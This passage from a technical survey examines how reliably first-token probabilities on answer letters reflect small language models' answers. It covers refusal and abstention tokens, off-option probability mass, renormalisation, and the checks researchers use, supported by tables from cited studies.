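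Some of that rise is unavoidable, because probability taken from one token has to go to others. But if the lost 0.12 had gone to the remaining tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities, "I" would have reached only about 0.012. The actual rise was larger, which supports the claim that choosing a letter competes with refusing. The effect is still small compared with the drop from 0.5 to 0.05 that the instruction causes, so these ten heads can't be the whole explanation.

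The experiment also failed to generalise. In Qwen, the letter remained after the intervention and the refusal token didn't return. The paper's limitations section reports the same failure under the system prompt that forces a letter, which is the setting most like a first-token evaluation. The behavioural evidence that the instruction suppresses refusal is therefore stronger than the evidence for how it does so.

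### Missing information and unanswerable questions

Most of this evidence concerns harmful requests, but models decline for other reasons too. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) studied whether the first-token distribution can be used to predict the type of reply. They collected about 3,000 chats in four classes: harmful requests, messages of thanks, greetings and ordinary conversation. For each chat, they recorded the log probabilities of the whole vocabulary at the reply's first token. They then used a simple classifier to label each chat based on the three others with the most similar distributions. It was at least 99.4% accurate for three small models (Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 1B).

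Those labels describe the chats rather than the replies, so the accuracy doesn't directly measure how well the method predicts a written refusal. Some of the apparent mistakes were "ordinary" requests that referred to missing text, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below. On a two-dimensional map of the distributions, these tended to lie close to the harmful requests. In another test, a system message forbade the model to give a recipe for Black Forest cake, and the first-token distribution also moved towards the refusals.

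A model that lacks information can begin its reply much like one that objects to the request. Kainan and Zychlinski give examples of the incomplete requests but don't report how many there were, and reducing a whole vocabulary to a two-dimensional map can distort distances. The finding suggests that replies that decline for several different reasons look similar at the first token, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

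The evidence on abstentions is more systematic. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no known answer, some came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and some required several documents, one of which was missing. The models replied in free text, without options to choose from.

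The researchers ran the models on a separate pool of unanswerable questions and collected the first tokens of the replies that declined. After human annotators had checked them, 17 tokens remained, including "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately", "Cannot", "Unclear", "Unknown" and "Insufficient". For each question, they then compared the highest logit in this set, $A$, with the highest logit among all other tokens, $C$:

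$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in C} L(t;x) - \max_{t \in A} L(t;x)$$

A negative $\Delta$ means that an abstention token is the most likely first token, so a greedy reply will start with it. This is the second sense of "outweigh", which compares single tokens rather than totals. In the table with "I" at 0.40 and A at 0.25, $\Delta$ is $\ln(0.25/0.40)$, or −0.47, so this case counts as abstaining even though the options hold 60% of the probability.

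The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model did in its full greedy reply in 97.6% of cases. Most exceptions started to answer and then changed course. This accuracy is impressive for a single token, but it depends on the free-form setting, where few real answers start with "I". In a multiple-choice survey, the same 17 tokens would also include the first token of "I would choose B".

The first token also doesn't indicate whether the model is right to decline. By this measure, the models declined 32% of the answerable questions and answered nearly 30% of the unanswerable ones.

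Nguyen, Xu and colleagues also identified a small set of components in each model, typically about 5% of the total, that control whether it answers or abstains. Those that favour answering tended to sit in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining. Even on questions where the model rightly abstained, the balance favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the layers, then shifted towards abstaining. In one unanswerable example, Qwen 3.5 4B ended with $\Delta = 3.25$, which makes the leading answer token about 26 times as probable as the leading abstention token.

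This resembles the WMDP result, where letters led in the middle layers and refusals in open-ended replies built up slowly. If abstention depends on a late correction, a prompt that demands a letter might prevent it by strengthening the early push towards an answer. This link is speculative, since Nguyen, Xu and colleagues didn't test multiple choice. Their results also don't fit a simple competition between answering and abstaining, because removing the parts that favour answering mostly turned abstentions into answers, when it should have produced more abstentions.

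### Why synonyms are a different case

In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) gave the synonym problem that name because different wordings of one answer compete for the same probability. Asked to choose the most populous nation in North America from a list, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada". If the list has "U.S. of A." instead of "USA", GPT-3 ranks "Canada" higher, because most of the probability for the right answer has gone to more common names.

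Their correction divides each option's probability by the probability it would have without the question:

$$\text{score}(o) = \frac{P(o \mid x)}{P(o \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Here $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short generic lead-in such as "the answer is:". The score adjusts for how rare a phrase is and favors the option whose probability the question raises by the largest factor. Holtzman and colleagues report better accuracy than with plain probabilities on most of their datasets. They also mention in passing that generic answers such as "I don't know" often have high probability, but their correction doesn't address these. If a refusal takes 80% of the probability and reduces every option's probability by the same factor, every score falls by that factor and the top-scoring option stays the same.

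A researcher who knew all the synonyms could add the probability on "bathtub" to the option "whirlpool bath", but the probability on "I don't have personal opinions" belongs to none of the options. Renormalisation shares it out among them, which assumes that a model that declines would otherwise have answered in the same proportions. That may be true, but a researcher can't confirm it from the first-token distribution.

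Synonyms and refusals also need different remedies. Using six older models, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that synonyms mostly stop mattering once the prompt lists the options and includes one or two solved examples. With two examples, synonyms could have changed an instruction-tuned model's choice in at most 5% of cases. Listing the options shows which wording to use but doesn't address the cause of a refusal. In the WMDP comparison, "I" still had about half the probability with all four options listed.

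Wiegreffe and colleagues base that 5% on a bound that is also informative about refusals. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the two leading options and $M$ the option mass. Synonyms can't change which option wins if

$$1 - M < p_1 - p_2$$

because even giving all the missing probability to the runner-up wouldn't close the gap. When this holds, declining text can't outweigh the options in either sense. The option mass must be above one half, and the leading option must be more probable than any token outside the list. But the model may still decline quite often. With $p_1 = 0.65$, $p_2 = 0.05$ and an option mass of 0.70, the condition holds easily, yet up to 30% of sampled replies could be refusals. For a knowledge test that hardly matters, since the top letter is the same either way. For an opinion survey, that 30% may be part of the result.

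When the researcher lists "Refused" as an option with its own letter, a reply that begins "I'd rather not say" is another way of giving that listed answer, so its probability belongs to that option.

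## Which small models put their probability outside the answer letters

A small model that puts little probability on the answer letters may start its reply with a refusal, a polite preamble or an answer to a different question. Researchers have measured the total probability outside the answer letters, the probability on tokens that begin a refusal, and the share of full replies that refuse, but they have seldom measured more than one of these on the same questions. A high figure for one doesn't imply a high figure for the others.

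### Llama 2 and Mistral on opinion questions

Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model with seven billion parameters, is the clearest case of a small model that declines opinion questions. Wang and colleagues tested it in 2024 alongside the 13B and 70B versions, two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. They took 414 questions about public issues from the polls Santurkar and colleagues had used, and asked each one ten times, reordering the options each time.

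The models wrote their replies under greedy decoding. A classifier trained on hand-labelled replies then identified the option given in each reply, with 99% accuracy on held-out examples. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which this text answer differs from the most probable answer letter. It was 66.2% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 13.3% for the 70B version. The refusal rate fell from 51.4% to under 10% between the same two models.

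The 51.4% refusal rate is the share of written replies that were refusals, not the share of first-token probability on declining text. Wang and colleagues didn't report the option mass, and the letters may still have held a good deal of probability when the greedy reply was a refusal. In a separate test, the researchers sampled replies at temperatures of up to 0.9, and both the refusal rate and the mismatch rate fell, as one would expect if the letters were often nearly as probable as the first token of a refusal.

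The mismatch rate also differs from the refusal rate. The classifier assigned replies such as "I don't have personal opinions" to the listed option "Refused". If that option's letter was also the most probable, the refusal didn't count as a mismatch. A considerable part of the mismatch came from replies that did choose an option, but not the one with the most probable letter.

Stricter instructions helped most of the models. The loosest instruction was to select one of the listed options, and a stricter one was to start with a single letter. Of the six models, all except Llama-2-7B-Chat refused most often under the loosest instruction. The mismatch rate fell as the instructions became stricter for every model except Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2.

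Showing an example of the answer format often made first-token readings less reliable. The example was a dummy question with the answer "C". With it in the prompt, Llama-2-70B-Chat gave C the highest letter probability on about 85% of questions, compared with 32.1% under the strict instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the letters. So a first-token reading can be wrong because the model copies a letter from the prompt, even when it is not about to refuse.

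On MMLU, the models had no solved examples and an instruction to give only a single letter.

| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy of text answers | Accuracy of first-token scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
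| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The 51.4% in the first row matches the model's refusal rate on opinion questions by coincidence, and the two figures measure different things. The two readings disagreed on half the questions, but their accuracies were only six points apart, so comparing overall scores would have hidden most of the disagreement. Refusals occurred here too. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, but first-token scoring still gave it an accuracy score for that subject.

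Wang and colleagues also used entropy to measure how much each model's answers varied over the ten option orders. Entropy is zero if the answer never changes. Under the loosest instruction, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an entropy of 1.19 for first-token answers and 0.41 for text answers. They conclude that text answers are more robust. That may well be right, but a model that refused a question all ten times would also have zero entropy, so some of the apparent stability may be consistent refusal.

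### Thirteen models on personality questionnaires

*The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for off-option mass itself in more recent small models. It covers 13 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all with reasoning switched off. The models rated themselves on a five-point scale in two personality questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which covers narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

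Each prompt gave the model one of five personas, such as a 28-year-old who likes street photography and yoga, and a statement to rate, such as "Is talkative". The researchers used five versions each of the persona, the instruction and the statement, and five sets of symbols for the scale: 1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e and x1–x5. Combining these gave 625 prompts for each persona and statement. The researchers reworded the personas themselves, took the statements from earlier work and adapted the instructions from that work. They also added format requirements to the instructions, such as replying with only the symbol.

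| Model | Off-option mass, Big Five Inventory | Off-option mass, Short Dark Triad |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 13.5% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 18.1% | 18.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 33.5% | 36.1% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 31.3% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 0.1% |
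| Qwen3-14B | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.5% | 14.4% |

Most of the models left roughly 10% to 15% of their probability outside the options. The two larger Ministral models left about a third, while the two larger Qwen3 models left almost none.

Schwager and colleagues treat this probability as a failure to follow the format, and they renormalise over the options before comparing answers. They don't report which tokens received it, so the share that went to refusal text is unknown. Some of it may have gone to preambles instead. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, Qwen3-0.6B gave "Sure" a probability of 0.407 as its first token, and "I" only 0.071.

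The figures are some evidence against refusals. If particular statements had provoked refusals, the probability outside the answer letters should have varied from statement to statement and probably been higher on the Short Dark Triad, whose content is more unpleasant. But the averages were similar on the two questionnaires, and for Ministral-3-8B on the Big Five Inventory, the standard deviation was only 2.9 percentage points, apparently across combinations of persona and statement. These figures don't rule out a claim of inability such as "As an AI, I don't have a personality", which could be equally likely for every statement. Having a persona should make such a reply less likely, but nobody tested the models without one.

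The off-option mass is also averaged over five sets of symbols, so an average of 18% could mean 18% under every set, or 90% under one set and none under the others. One set is Roman numerals, in which "I" can be either an option or the first word of a refusal, as with the letter I in a list of ten options. In the fifth of the prompts that used Roman numerals, "I don't have a personality" would have counted as the lowest rating and reduced the off-option mass.

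A model can put little probability outside the options and still give unstable answers. Qwen3-8B put only 0.1% of its probability outside the options, but its ratings on the Big Five Inventory still moved by an average of 0.63 scale steps between prompts with the same meaning.

### Models that leave almost nothing outside the letters

*Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) reports far smaller figures for four other instruction-tuned models. The study tested whether ordinary open models could match Jev, a commercial system that returns a probability for each option without writing text. Its main test set contains 2,352 questions, such as which team should handle a request or whether a case satisfies a set of rules. Each model receives the evidence, the question and the lettered options in its usual chat format, with an instruction to select one letter and reasoning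 switched off.

| Model | Mean off-option mass | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.09% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.52% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.37% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.01% | 0.2% |

On two other question sets, the average never exceeded 0.7%. On the few questions where a letter wasn't the most probable token, the models seem to have rejected the options. Gemma 4 12B's most probable token was "Neither" on nine questions in the main set. Gemma 4 31B's was "NONE" or "None" on seven in another set whose options didn't fit the evidence. These replies are declining text because they don't choose an option, but a list of refusal openings such as "I" and "As" would miss them.

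Geuter and colleagues then removed the chat markers and presented the same text as a plain prompt ending in "Answer:". The average option mass fell from 99.99% to 69.6% for Gemma 4 31B, from 99.5% to 74.4% for Gemma 4 12B, and from 99.9% to 30.1% for Qwen3.5-4B. Qwen3.5-4B's overall score, which combines accuracy and calibration, fell only from 63.6 to 61.5, so its letter probabilities still ranked the options about as well as before.

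The missing probability might have been on answer letters with a space in front. Geuter and colleagues describe reading the tokens "A", "B" and so on. If they didn't also count the versions with a space, the options' true total probability under the plain prompt was higher than these figures.

Geuter and colleagues' low averages in chat format are compatible with the 10% to 15% that Schwager and colleagues found, because the two studies used different models, questions and option symbols. No experiment separates the effects of these differences. Geuter and colleagues also asked for decisions based on supplied evidence, which leaves little reason for a reply that disclaims an opinion.

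### The missing measurement for inability statements

No published study seems to report a small model that puts most of its first-token probability on a statement that it can't answer when asked a multiple-choice opinion question. The invented example in the first section, which gives declining text a probability of 0.76, would fit a model that refuses as often as Llama-2-7B-Chat. However, Wang and colleagues counted that model's replies without publishing its first-token probabilities.

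The closest measurement with listed options concerns refusals. In the comparison by Epifantsev and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct put an average of about half its probability on "I" for hazardous questions that it usually refused when they were asked in open form. Burdisso and colleagues found a higher probability on "I", 0.95, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but they used harmful requests without options.

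*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B's statements that it lacks information most often open with "As", and next most often with "There". Those are tokens to look for, but the finding doesn't show how much probability they would take from the answer letters.

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) scored 19 models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters on claims about climate science. It renormalised the probabilities over the letters A to D, so its percentages don't show how much probability the models put outside those letters.

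The table below keeps the three quantities apart. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Source | Model | Questions and prompt | Off-option mass | Probability on declining tokens | Full replies that decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | opinion polls, options listed | – | – | 51.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-2-70B-Chat | opinion polls, options listed | – | – | under 10% |
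| Schwager and colleagues | Ministral-3-8B | personality ratings with a persona | 33.5% and 36.1% | – | – |
| Schwager and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | personality ratings with a persona | 0.1% | – | – |
| Geuter and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | decisions from evidence, chat format | 0.09% | – | – |
| Geuter and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | decisions from evidence, plain text | 69.9% | – | – |
| Epifantsev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | hazardous knowledge, options listed, no letter-only instruction | at least about 50% | about 50%, on "I" | – |
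| Burdisso and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | harmful requests | no options | 95%, on "I" | – |

The 50% off-option mass for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follows from the probability on "I", which lies outside the letters A to D.

### Is small size the cause?

Model size alone is a poor predictor of how much probability falls outside the answer letters. The best evidence that size matters comes from Llama 2, whose mismatch rate on MMLU fell from 51.4% to 35.3% and then 13.2% as model size increased. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models follow instructions better. The newer families don't show the same pattern. Off-option mass on the Big Five Inventory rose with size in Gemma 4, changed little in Llama 3, and was much higher in the two larger Ministral models than in the smallest. In Qwen3 it increased up to 4B and then almost disappeared at 8B. In Geuter and colleagues' tests, the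 4B model left less probability outside the letters than the 12B and 27B models.

The newer figures, from Schwager and colleagues, only cover models up to 14B parameters, and more than half of Llama 2's improvement on MMLU came between 13B and 70B. A benefit from size could therefore appear in models larger than those they tested.

Models of similar size can also differ widely. Among three models with about eight billion parameters each, Ministral-3-8B put 33.5% of its probability outside the options on the Big Five Inventory, Llama-3.1-8B put 12.9% and Qwen3-8B put 0.1%. On MMLU, the 7B Mistral v0.2 had a lower mismatch rate than the 70B Llama 2.

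Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, found a similar contrast in accuracy. They compared ordinary first-token scoring with scoring after an answer prefix, a phrase placed at the start of the model's reply so that an option comes next. The prefix raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on MMLU from 33.9% to 72.1%, but Qwen-2-7B's only from 68.9% to 69.1%. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Gemma-2-9B went from 31.8% to 98.3%. It could clearly answer the questions, but the letters' probabilities at the start of its reply didn't reflect that.

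An extra instruction in the prompt helped Gemma-2-9B nearly as much, raising its MMLU score to 70.2%, but it lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's score from 65.1% to 58.1%. So even the differences between model families depend on the prompt. These accuracies don't show how much probability lay outside the answer letters or whether any of it belonged to refusals.

#### Training and subject

Instruction tuning doesn't generally push probability away from the options. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), models had to continue a text with one of a few words, such as "Red" or "Blue". Nearly all the instruction-tuned versions gave those words more total probability than their base versions did. The exceptions were Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-1.5-34B, on one type of problem.

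Geuter and colleagues got more mixed results when they gave base and instruction-tuned versions the same plain prompt. The tuned version had higher option mass for Gemma 4 31B (69.6% against 66.1%) and Gemma 4 12B (74.4% against 66.1%), but lower for Qwen3.5-4B (30.1% against 55.6%). The chat format made a much larger difference. With it, the tuned Gemma 4 31B put 99.99% of its probability on the letters, while the base version put 0.13% there and nearly all the rest on words that continued the unfamiliar chat markers, such as "thought" and "system".

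Refusals probably depend more on what a model learned to decline during tuning than on its size. The two Mistral-7B-Instruct versions are the same size, but v0.2 refused opinion questions more often than v0.1. Wang and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety guardrails in v0.2, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Such training affects only some subjects. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every moral-scenarios question but answered much of the rest of MMLU. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's high probability on "I" was measured on hazardous questions selected for refusal. A model can therefore put most of its probability on the answer letters in a science test and still decline a large part of an opinion survey.

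#### The same models under different prompts

The most direct evidence against model size as the explanation comes from changing the prompt while keeping the same model. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer a reading-comprehension question correctly, given only a short note about the passage. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The prompt quoted the reading question in full, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D.

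Qwen3-4B began by answering the quoted question. One of the letters A to D was its most probable first token on 118 of 120 prompts, and the five permitted numbers had a median total probability of about $1.4 \times 10^{-15}$. In one example, the model wrote "A" and then gave its forecast, "50", on the next line, after the scored position. The permitted numbers can therefore have almost no probability at the scored position even when the model doesn't refuse.

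Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B had the same problem, although they had put at most 2.2% of their probability outside the options on the personality questionnaires. After Guo and colleagues deleted the quoted instruction, these two models and Qwen3-4B no longer gave a letter the highest first-token probability on any of the 64 test questions. For a Mistral model, adding a space that its chat template had left out reduced the share of questions on which a letter was the most probable first token from 47% to 2%, even with the quoted instruction in place.

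With this prompt, the median option mass was below one half for all nine models, including larger ones such as Qwen3-32B. Guo and colleagues found a related failure in lm-polygraph, a software library that estimates how confident a model is in its answers. One of its methods quotes a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of "True". On 500 MMLU questions, the most probable token was instead one of the letters A to D on 387 for Qwen3-4B, 496 for Qwen3-8B and all 500 for Qwen3-14B. Larger models failed more often here, perhaps because they more reliably follow the instruction quoted with the question.

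## Checking whether a reading can be kept

Renormalised percentages don't show how much probability the letters originally had, so a researcher needs other evidence before publishing them, and four checks provide most of it. They are worth running on a sample of questions for each new combination of model and prompt, because a missing space or a quoted instruction can invalidate a reading method that worked elsewhere.

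### The checks in order

The first step is to record the option mass for each question. Renormalisation already divides by it, so this takes no extra computation. A low value doesn't show what the model is about to write instead. Guo and colleagues take the median over all questions and call anything below 0.5 a collapse. But the median can be high even when a minority of questions fail. In one of their tests, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 had a median option mass of 0.99, but the option mass was below 0.5 on seven of 64 questions, and the lowest was 0.002.

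A reading with a high option mass can also be useless. Guo and colleagues tested G-Eval, a published prompt that has a model grade summaries. The prompt ends without a space, so they put a space before each of the five grades, and Qwen3-4B's option mass rose from about 0.00001 to 0.99. But the tokeniser treats that space as a separate token, so all five grades began with the same token and every summary got the same first-token score.

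The next check is to look at the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. "I" suggests a refusal, "Sure" a preamble, and a bare space a formatting fault. In 1,024 readings from eight models, Guo and colleagues found only 13 in which this check disagreed with the option mass. In some of these, for example, an option was the most probable token but the options together had less than half the probability. The two checks usually agreed partly because the option mass was usually close to zero or one. They will disagree more often for a model that refuses some of the time, because "I" can be more probable than any single option even when the options together have most of the probability.

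The top token can also be misleading. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it was "A" on 49 of 64 questions. This was the article in replies that began "A clever question!" or "A nice", though it looks like an answer to the quoted question.

To find that out, a researcher has to run a third check, letting the model continue writing from the scored position. Guo and colleagues generated up to 16 tokens with greedy decoding. On 63 of 64 questions, Qwen3-4B answered the quoted question first and then gave a forecast. Phi-3-mini also answered the quoted question on 63, but gave a forecast in only 27 of those replies, partly because some of its answers used up the 16 tokens.

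Greedy decoding is enough to expose a model that always does the wrong thing, but it can miss a refusal that happens three times in ten. A researcher worried about refusals should therefore sample several replies per question. Even if none of 20 sampled replies is a refusal, the true refusal rate could be as high as 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval).

The last check is to classify the replies. Useful categories are a choice of one listed option, a refusal, an inability statement, an abstention, and an answer to some other question. A reply that opens with a preamble should be classified by what follows it. Guo and colleagues sorted their replies with fixed rules about the opening words, then had three people label 100 of them. The labelers agreed with one another on 99 replies and with the rules on 92. Most of the eight disagreements with the rules were answers that had been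 classified under the rules as general prose, such as "Based on the note, the correct answer is D". None of the eight came from a Qwen3 model, so rules that work for one family of models may fail on another.

A researcher who wants to keep the renormalised figures needs to know whether the letters' relative probabilities carry any information about the question. Classification doesn't show this, because it only shows what the model writes when it is free to write anything.

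### Testing the figures against a known outcome

The forecasts in *Scoring the Wrong Question* could be right or wrong, so Guo and colleagues were able to test them. They used 240 passages from reading exams, and each model did three jobs:

- It wrote a note of at most 32 words about the passage, without seeing the exam question.
- It answered the question with only the note to go on.
- It forecast how many of 100 such readers would answer correctly.

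The forecasting prompt again included the quoted letter instruction, which had led Qwen3-4B to put a letter first in 118 of 120 earlier cases. In 60 of those cases, the note was about an unrelated passage, and a letter still came first in 58 of them, so the model wasn't just copying an answer from the note.

To get a single forecast, the researchers renormalised the probabilities of the five permitted numbers, from 10 to 90, and took their weighted average. With $q(o)$ for the renormalised probability of the number $o$, the forecast is

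$$p = \sum_{o} \frac{o}{100}\, q(o)$$

They used two scores to compare the forecast $p$ with the model's own result as a reader. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a random passage the reader got right has a higher forecast than a random passage it got wrong, with ties counting as half. Random forecasts score 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower Brier scores are better.

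They scored each model twice, at the first token of the reply and again after an answer prefix, "Out of 100 such readers, about".

| | First token of the reply | After the answer prefix |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, average of Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B | 0.493 | 0.615 |
| AUC, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.523 | 0.604 |
| Brier score, average of the Qwen3 models | 0.475 | 0.254 |
| Brier score, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.264 | 0.252 |

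The Qwen3 forecasts read at the first token could not be distinguished from chance (95% interval for AUC: 0.439 to 0.546). Qwen3-4B's most probable number was 10 on 223 of the 240 passages, although it got 160 of them right when it was the reader. Someone who saw only the renormalised figures might have concluded the model was very pessimistic about its readers.

The answer prefix raised the average AUC of the Qwen3 models by 0.122, with an interval of 0.045 to 0.199. For Qwen3-14B alone, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The ranking is still weak, and the forecasts are poor as probabilities. Forecasting 50% for every passage would give a Brier score of 0.250, slightly better than either figure in the right-hand column.

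Guo and colleagues also tried marking off the quoted question with "BEGIN" and "END" and telling Qwen3-4B not to answer it, but the option mass stayed below one half on 43 of 64 questions, compared with two for the answer prefix. Deleting the quoted instruction raised the median option mass above 0.9998 on all three Qwen3 models, but their average AUC was only 0.565, against 0.616 for the answer prefix in the same run. Two prompts can therefore both put nearly all the probability on the permitted numbers and still differ in how informative the readings are.

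The models' written forecasts were no better either. Numbers taken from the full replies had an average AUC of 0.536 across the three Qwen3 models and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.613 for the answer prefix. The written numbers hardly varied. Qwen3-14B, for example, wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages. The probabilities probably ranked the passages better because they can shift a little from passage to passage even when the most likely number stays the same.

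### When tiny probabilities are still informative

The second experiment in *Scoring the Wrong Question* tests the lm-polygraph library's confidence method, which reads the probability of "True" although its prompt labels the two choices "(A) True" and "(B) False". Guo and colleagues ran it on 500 MMLU questions and 500 from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without listed options. They compared the library's reading with two alternatives, checking each against whether the model's answer was correct. The first alternative renormalised "True" against "False" at the same position. The second added the answer prefix "The possible answer is (" and compared A with B.

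| AUC, average of Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" renormalised against "False" | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| A against B after the answer prefix | 0.632 | 0.868 |

For each of these models, the median total probability of "True" and "False" was at most $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$ on MMLU and $5.1 \times 10^{-8}$ on TriviaQA. Any sensible threshold would reject these readings. Yet the renormalised probability ranked the answers about as well as the one read after the answer prefix, where the options had nearly all the probability. Guo and colleagues compared 14 confidence methods from the library, and on TriviaQA the renormalised probability also beat the best of them, which had an AUC of 0.815.

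Splitting the probability of "True" into two factors shows why renormalisation helped. With $M$ for the option mass and $R$ for the share of it that belongs to "True",

$$\log P(\text{True}) = \log M + \log R$$

For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, $R$ alone had an AUC of 0.674, but $M$ tended to be smaller when the model's answer was correct. When the model was about to write an answer letter, that letter tended to be more probable if it was correct, which left less probability for everything else. Combining the two factors lowered the AUC to 0.423, worse than guessing. Renormalisation removed a source of error here, but in an opinion survey it can remove the only sign that the model was going to decline.

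The size of the option mass doesn't distinguish good readings from bad ones either. Qwen3-4B's median option mass on TriviaQA was $6.4 \times 10^{-15}$, and its renormalised score had an AUC of 0.859. Qwen3-14B's median in the forecasting task was more than 2,000 times as large, but its AUC was 0.496. A low option mass is a good reason to distrust a reading, but only a test against a known target can show whether the ratio between the options is informative.

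An opinion survey has no answer key, so this test is hard to carry out. The nearest equivalent is to sample full replies, set aside the refusals, and check whether the model's choices in the rest match the proportions predicted by the letters' probabilities. This works for a question the model declines half the time, but if it always declines, there are no choices to compare with the renormalised percentages.

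A researcher could also use the same format for questions with known answers, such as which option a person would choose after the prompt has stated that person's view. If the letter probabilities favored the correct options, this would show that they can reflect the model's answer under that prompt. It would be weaker evidence about questions on the model's own opinions, where the reason for declining is different.

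### How low is too low

Researchers who set a minimum option mass have chosen very different values. Guo and colleagues use 0.5. The threshold is 0.10 in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, the study of how models choose numbers, and 0.90 in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026). Montero-Porras and colleagues had seven models play two games, in which they chose how much to take from a shared resource or pay into a common fund, usually any whole number from 0 to 30. The researchers measured how much more probable a number became when the prompt had already filled it in.

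The thresholds also apply to different sums:

| Source | Threshold | Probability it applies to | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 0.5 | first tokens of the options, median over questions | a warning about the prompt |
| Montero-Porras and colleagues | 0.90 | valid answers among the five most probable tokens | exclusion of that model and prompt from analyses of the full distribution |
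| *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* | 0.10 | a complete number followed by the end of the reply or a new line | exclusion of that model and prompt |

These thresholds are better understood as minimums for coverage than as tests of reliability. At 0.10, the published distribution may describe only a tenth of what the model would do, while at 0.90 it describes at least nine tenths. None of the thresholds was set by measuring where the options' shares stop being reliable, and the True/False experiment suggests that no single point holds for all tasks.

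#### The collective-action study

Montero-Porras and colleagues never fill in missing probabilities, which avoids errors from guessing the probabilities of letters outside a truncated list. But the sum over the five most probable tokens can be low either because the model is about to write something else or because its probability is spread over many valid answers. If every number is a single token and a model divides its probability evenly among ten numbers, the sum is only 50%, even though the model always answers. The researchers acknowledge that models with spread-out probabilities may fail the test.

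This could affect their main result. If a filled-in number strongly influences the model's output, the probability concentrates on one answer and the reading passes easily. If the suggestion has no effect and no answer is strongly favored, the probability may be too spread out to pass. Dropping those cases would make suggestions look more influential than they are. It is hard to tell whether this happened, because the tables use the same dash for low coverage and for failed calls to the interface. The researchers also give two different reasons for excluding an eighth model, Qwen3-235B, citing the provider's interface in one place and low coverage in another.

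#### The number-choice study

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, the prompt asks for a random whole number between 1 and an upper limit, and the author measures how far the model's probabilities are from an even spread. The measure is total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the spread even. For the range 1 to 30, the threshold of 0.10 excludes three combinations of model and prompt:

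- Mistral-7B-v0.3, a base model, with 0.027 of its probability on valid answers;
- gemma-2-2b-it, an instruction-tuned model, with 0.026 after the answer prefix "Answer:";
- the same gemma-2-2b-it without the answer prefix, with 0.002.

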